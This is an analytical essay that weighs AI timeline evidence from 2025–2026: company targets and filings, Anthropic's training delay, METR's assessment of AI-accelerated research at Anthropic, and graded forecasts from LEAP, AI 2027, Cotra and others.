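Precise statements are more informative because events can prove them wrong. OpenAI's research targets illustrate both the value of precision and how easily it is lost. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a "legitimate AI researcher" that would handle entire research projects on its own.

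By June 2026, in 新智元's description, the intern was to solve a few small research problems independently within a limited time. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own metrics. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's definition, which by then required only that the system carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". A system could meet this definition but not the earlier description, since the person directing a project may do the hardest part.

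OpenAI deserves some credit for naming a month almost a year ahead and having something to show when that month came. The result would have been much stronger evidence if the company had fixed the definition at the start and let outsiders judge the system. Altman's statement to TIME has the same problem, because nobody outside OpenAI will be able to test an internal system and the standard is whether Altman himself would call it AGI. He therefore cannot really be proved wrong.

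A precise number can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This shows that agents ran a great deal, but not how much of their output was useful.

Changes of mind are informative because constant factors, such as a founder's original optimism, don't explain them well. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". By September, Amodei had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly.

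He attributes this change to faster progress since the summer and to the attack on Hugging Face. Only the faster progress bears directly on timelines. Anthropic's circumstances had also changed. It was preparing to sell shares, and the attack had drawn attention to the behaviour of a competitor's models. His change of mind is still better evidence than another confident date would have been, because he named a recent development inside AI companies that outsiders could later look for.

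### The share-offering document

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, known as an S-1. If the document contains a seriously misleading claim, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. American law gives companies some protection for forecasts they make in other settings, but not for those in a first share offering. False claims are therefore much riskier in an S-1 than on a podcast.

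In this document, Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to call for extra caution. Taken alone, this looks like unusually good testimony, because the company made the statement under legal liability and about its own operations in the near future.

However, a company faces more liability for leaving out a risk that materialises than for warning of one that never does, which is why lawyers fill such documents with things that "may" happen. Anthropic would probably have included some warning about acceleration even if it thought the threshold was a year or two away. The word "imminently" is stronger evidence of what Anthropic expects, because the lawyers could have covered the risk without it.

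The sentence is not clearly against Anthropic's interests either. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan in the original October filing was to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. An investor who accepts this plan would read "may imminently meet" as good news. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down the dangers to sound as normal as possible.

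The statement is good evidence that Anthropic's research was speeding up and that the company's lawyers did not think the threshold was far off. It is weaker evidence that AGI was near, because research could go twice as fast and still be a long way from achieving it.

### A delay of six weeks, or of two days

A statement is weak evidence of what the speaker believes unless the speaker gives something up to make it. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be worthwhile for someone who sincerely holds a belief but not for someone who is pretending to. Even paying a large sum doesn't signal sincerity if a pretender would gladly pay it too.

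In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company would use the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

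Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can use any better methods the staff find before it begins.

Amodei counts the time lost on one model, while Lifland estimates the time gained before AI becomes dangerous. Neither figure measures the cost to Anthropic, which is what matters for a signal. As a rough illustration, suppose the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks without it would cost about $0.8 billion in sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the company could easily afford to lose that much to improve its reputation with regulators,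 recruits or investors.

Anthropic's other actions may have set it back more than the delayed training run, which drew more attention. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. It has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By his estimate, the waiting period could matter several times more than the delayed training run.

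Anthropic's earlier position makes the delay somewhat more convincing. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later Anthropic delayed a run on its own. Outsiders can't check, though, whether the run would otherwise have been ready in November. Better security against theft would also be sensible for any company with a valuable model, even if AGI were decades away. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic takes its own warnings seriously, and only slight evidence about when AGI will arrive.

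### METR compares the public and private reports

The best way to find out whether a company exaggerates is to compare its public statements with its private writing. METR was able to do this for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because the company gave it an unpublished version.

In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim that the speed-up was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. Brinsa adds that METR used numbers from this version to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's indicators,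 and got 1.97.

The public wording, "less than two", accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. The estimate was only 0.03 below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because it bore on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

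This counts against the simplest form of the sceptics' objection, that Anthropic always exaggerates how fast AI is advancing. If it did, the public report should have been more dramatic than the private one, but it was more reassuring. The company's incentives seem to depend on the document. Faster progress makes the company look important in an essay or a pitch to investors. In a risk report, however, crossing a threshold invites questions about whether its precautions are adequate, so the company has a reason to report progress just below the threshold.

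One report from one company can't establish a general pattern, and Anthropic may be more open than most. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it was not leaving out the worst. But the comparison suggests that readers should ask what a company would gain from making a particular claim in a particular place, instead of discounting everything it says equally.

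Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion piece, put the recent pace of improvement at about twice the earlier rate. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

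If he is right, the redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic's methods have sped up its research, since it would otherwise have less to hide. But Anthropic would also want to hide evidence that its progress was less impressive than it seemed. METR saw the redacted material and still concluded that research had sped up, which makes this second explanation less likely. Readers are then trusting the judgment of METR, which has no shares to sell, instead of Anthropic's.

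## How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters can be judged by how their past predictions turned out, without guessing at their motives. Over the past two years or so, AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies have mostly expected somewhat faster progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* mostly predicted the same.

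### Who came closest

In October 2026 Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

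Many of the numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too.

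| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | median expert 14%, Todd 23% | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
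| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as within the range he gave. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI came close to that level more than three years early. The only forecast he may have set too high is $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

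He says he made his early errors because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend. He often chose a number halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming problems soon after the experts had predicted 14%. The gap is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out below the article, the set had only 15 problems. The experts had expected about two correct answers, and the model gave five. Todd cites a score of 53% by the end of 2025, but the problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different sets.

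Superforecasters may also be catching up. In spring 2026 they expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts did, and since the previous summer they had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Assuming that little will change works well for many questions about world events, but it probably made superforecasters slow to adjust to AI.

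Todd's verdict on the leaders requires more judgment than the others, because someone else has to decide what outcome would prove a chief executive's on-stage remark right, whereas panellists answer a fixed question with a number.

### A mathematics problem solved 28 years early

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank, but it took less than two years. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) counts two Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, among those resolved with substantial help from AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved the second on 20 November 2026.

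LEAP's experts were closer in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That wording is easier to satisfy because a person may do part of the work. The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

Very few people predicted the breakthrough. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as someone who did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about a result that specialists had misjudged by decades, although AI has exceeded expectations more in mathematics than in any other field.

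### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many dated numbers so that its scenario could be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, they had revised it to about 75%.

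In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the later stages.

The average covers some large errors in both directions:

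- **Revenue** grew faster than predicted. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
- **Programming scores** rose more slowly. The authors expected the best result on SWE-bench Verified to go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Time horizons** grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors' model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

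The time-horizon forecast was right if judged by its model but too fast if judged by its graph. The estimate of overall progress also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, while averaging over individual predictions put it at 75% to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the first method because they thought the second was worse.

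In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping a prediction known to have missed tends to raise the score, though recent data may well be a better guide to the current pace. They acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, and that their biggest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI.

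Naam, an outside critic, is much less generous. By his data on real use at OpenAI and Google, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times too high, or nearly seven doublings. His data cover everyday work at the companies, while the scenario's curve was based on METR's tidier tasks. His comparison is therefore a better test of whether the scenario describes real research than of whether it predicted METR's chart.

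Even so, progress at about 75% of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that most readers considered extreme. The scenario described the most likely course of events, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later and so even closer to what happened.

### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

Good forecasters have also been wrong. Cotra came third out of 421 people in a survey of predictions for 2025. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon at 50% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

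In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, a record but only half her year-end forecast. On 5 March, with ten months remaining, she wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible as the year-end figure and raised her guess to over 100 hours. In September GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, well above the January median.

The March guess may turn out too high. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in September becomes about 80 hours by the end of December. METR's margins of error are so wide that it may not be able to tell 80 hours from 100.

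How well a forecast scores can depend heavily on when it is graded. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025 just after GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt (2025) considered whether AI had made the very fast progress that some arguments had led him to take seriously, such as reaching an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. Anyone grading forecasters that month would have favoured the cautious ones, but six months later the record was 12 hours.

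### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Speaking about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together. The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore 10 September 2025.

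He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced. In October, after the deadline, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the claim that month, partly through private conversations with staff, and concluded that AI had written about half of the code Anthropic accepted into its shared projects.

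By January 2026, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The first official figure came in the autumn, when Anthropic's share-offering document put Claude's share of the company's code at over 90% in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026).

| Whose code | Evidence | Verdict |
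|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | about 90% on a minority of teams by October 2025 | roughly right |
| Anthropic, counting scripts that staff run once and discard | probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | close |
| Anthropic, merged code only | about 50% in October 2025, over 90% by September 2026 | late by one to 12 months |
| All professional programmers | much further behind than Anthropic | wrong |

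The last reading fits the original remark best, because Amodei was answering a question about employment in general, and one company's habits would be little reason to worry about the job market. The phrase "what we are finding" somewhat supports the narrower reading. Redwood Research called that reading charitable and still judged the prediction false.

One miss like this is only weak evidence of how good a forecaster Amodei is. Redwood Research interprets him as having given the event about a 65% chance of happening within six months, and so a 35% chance of not happening. A sceptic who gave it a 75% chance of not happening would have assigned about twice as much probability to the actual outcome (0.75 / 0.35 ≈ 2.1), so the miss would about double the odds that the sceptic was the better forecaster. Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei had not clearly admitted the error.

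### Turning leaders' dates into forecasts

Some failed forecasts are harder to defend by redefining their terms. Elon Musk's prediction of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025 clearly failed, since the best agents were then completing 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Sam Altman was more cautious, writing in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produced. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, also counts this as a miss. That seems right for the workforce as a whole, but programming was a partial exception. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

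The Ledger counts one hit in five settled forecasts. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The score makes the optimists look worse than it should, because the site picks the predictions that drew the most attention, and extreme claims draw attention partly because they are unlikely. Its grading can also test something other than the forecast. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. The Ledger marks this wrong because the number of radiologists grew, which shows that his career advice was bad but does not measure how well AI reads scans.

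Todd's finding that developments leaders expected within six months took six to 18 could help correct their current dates. Amodei's prediction fits this pattern if "the code" means Anthropic's merged code, which reached the predicted 90% between about seven and 18 months after he spoke. But the pattern could extend to longer forecasts in two ways. Leaders' dates might slip by up to a year however far off they are, or the predicted events might take up to three times as long as stated.

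The two versions give similar results for short forecasts but not for OpenAI's research goal of March 2028, which was 21 months away when the company published it. The latest date for that goal is March 2029 if forecasts slip by up to a year, and September 2031 if they take up to three times as long as predicted. Nearly all the settled forecasts are short, so they cannot show which version is right.

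Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". On a two-year forecast, that error could be as long as the forecast period. His larger prediction is still open. In March 2025 he said he was 70% or 80% confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within two, three or "maybe four" years, so the deadline could be as late as March 2029.

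### A panel that still expects AGI around 2050

Despite these results, most specialists have not adopted short timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's median expert, surveyed in April and May 2026, forecast AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast it in 2047.

The definition is strict. The system must be on sale, and it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

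The headline year also has a condition attached. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the dates apply only if it does. Multiplying the two gives rough overall probabilities:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057, so the panel is more doubtful than "2050" suggests. On average, however, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which would make it transformative AI. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but many of the experts seem to think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

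The question asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute once misreported the result of a similarly worded question. It had presented the share of panellists expected to choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the probability of that scenario, and it corrected the report after criticism.

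The panel's shorter-range forecasts give some reason to expect these dates to move. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was about five times as long at 50% success as at 80%. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon was already around eight hours in September 2026.

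Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. People who expect to keep revising their dates in one direction ought to make the full revision now. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, which makes it more striking that respondents have underestimated the pace of progress.

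But the experts could be too pessimistic about AI's progress on tests and still be right about AGI. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. That doesn't yet contradict a panellist who expects AGI in 2050 because companies adopt technology slowly or because some professions will resist automation for decades.

### How far a good record reaches

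The survey in which Cotra came third shows that near-term accuracy can settle little about longer-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 participants as mostly early-career people who followed AI closely. The group's median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 41%) and on RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

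Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. The result therefore doesn't show that people with short timelines understand AI better. If both groups predict next year's scores equally well, those scores will be about equally likely under either view and give little reason to favor one over the other.

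AI's effects outside the laboratory might distinguish the two views better, but forecasters have predicted them less accurately. The participants expected three AI companies to have $16 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. An older analysis from Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators, so forecasts of economic measures have not consistently erred in one direction.

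The settled forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Nearly all of them cover 2025 and 2026, when reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics, programming and several other fields together. A single guess about whether this method would keep working would have made a forecaster right or wrong on many questions at once. If a different method or a shortage of chips determines what happens in 2029, success in this period may be of little use in predicting who will be right then.

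## AI that speeds up AI research

The earliest forecast dates for AGI depend on a feedback loop where AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. If progress continued at a steady pace, AGI could arrive by 2027 or 2028 only if today's models were already close to it. If progress keeps accelerating, AI could improve much more in the same time.

Suppose that at the old pace of progress, AI is four years away from automating AI research. If AI assistance doubles the pace and the pace then stays constant, the remaining progress takes two years. If each year's worth of progress also raises the pace by half, it takes about 14 months. The forecast therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research now and whether the speed-up grows as models improve.

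### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about AI speeding up AI research beyond what the companies chose to publish. Then METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that donations fund METR.

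The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which also covers unreleased models. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index growth, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index growth, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
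| Index growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress in one year as it would have at its earlier rate. METR's overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks.

METR saw two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise would be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide.

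METR guesses that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. The figure is an informed opinion from people with unusual access, and it is much less certain than the speed-up itself.

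### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI had made earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising faster until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have produced both speed-ups, about a year apart.

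This account fits the public record well. Epoch's index has kept rising at roughly the pace it reached in 2024. If AI had sped up research across the whole industry, a clearer second acceleration should have appeared by now. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, so it may have had good reasons, which it could not publish, for rejecting this account.

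If Anthropic benefited from a one-time change in training, its pace should settle near the new level. If AI assistance is responsible, its pace should keep rising, and other companies with similar agents should speed up too.

A single unusually good model could also distort the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, and found a good fit with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Training a larger model could produce the jump without researchers working any faster, but the steeper slope afterward would still need an explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a jump alone was a defensible reading of the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models' scores rule it out.

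### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her derivation has three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
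2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With no extra compute for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace, researchers then need more and more help, and after several months the required uplift may be about 10 times.

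A tenfold labour uplift in this sense is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people slow each other down. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

If algorithms used to provide a share s of overall progress and the other sources continue at the same pace, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share was a half and 2.5 times if it was two thirds.

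| Overall pace due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |

The middle row is roughly METR's main estimate with 80% of the speed-up credited to AI. The last row applies the same 80% share to the estimate that includes all developers. METR could not decide between 1.9 and 1.4, and the choice changes the implied uplift by more than a factor of two.

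The second step is just as sensitive. If labour accounted for only a third of algorithmic progress and experiment compute for two thirds, the uplift would be the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. A 27-fold uplift would be hard to believe and would be a reason to doubt either the assumption or METR's estimate.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is encouraging for her argument, but her derivation can give anything from 2 to 27, so it would be consistent with many reported figures. How much the match supports her argument also depends on whether staff can judge their own speed.

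### What people report and what trials measure

METR has found that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2025). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. They were working at about 0.84 times their normal speed but believed it was 1.2 times, an overestimate by a factor of 1.4.

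If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, their 12 times would be about 8, but there is little reason to expect the same factor because they know the tools much better than the developers in the trial did and the models have improved enormously. It has also been a long time since they did comparable work without AI, so they are comparing their current speed with what they remember.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) said in its February update that the true effect was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work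 without it, so trials like this one, the best method for measuring uplift, become less reliable.

Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on self-reports. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, it asked about the value of their work separately from its speed. Someone who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of three days works much faster, but may not have needed the dashboard. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

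Code output provides a check that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated the real gain by assuming that coding once took half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the other half. Research output then rises by

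8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

This answer changes little if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It falls to about 2 times if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job and helps least with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

In the spring, Anthropic's staff put the uplift at about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as valuable as having every employee do everything four times faster. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress supports this doubt. Kwa uses a formula from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, so a fourfold uplift would make research 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. That is more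 than Anthropic reported, so either the staff were too optimistic or labour matters less to progress than the formula assumes.

Good evidence supports an uplift of 2 to 3 times in the spring. The much larger figures for the autumn depend on METR's redacted evidence and on staff impressions. They would also require the uplift to have grown very quickly over the summer, which is possible, but no public measurement confirms it.

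### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed both its forecasting method and its forecast dates during 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave these median dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
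| First-quarter update | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. This reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months.

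In August, Lifland and colleagues introduced a method that avoids choosing a horizon. They take the coding uplift u, subtract 1 to get the gain from AI, and assume that this gain keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

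which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he combined this with other methods. Starting from the staff's figure of 4, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives a date around May 2027. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in METR's second trial, and keeping five months gives May 2029. Two years of disagreement about the date come largely from disagreement about what AI is doing for programmers today.

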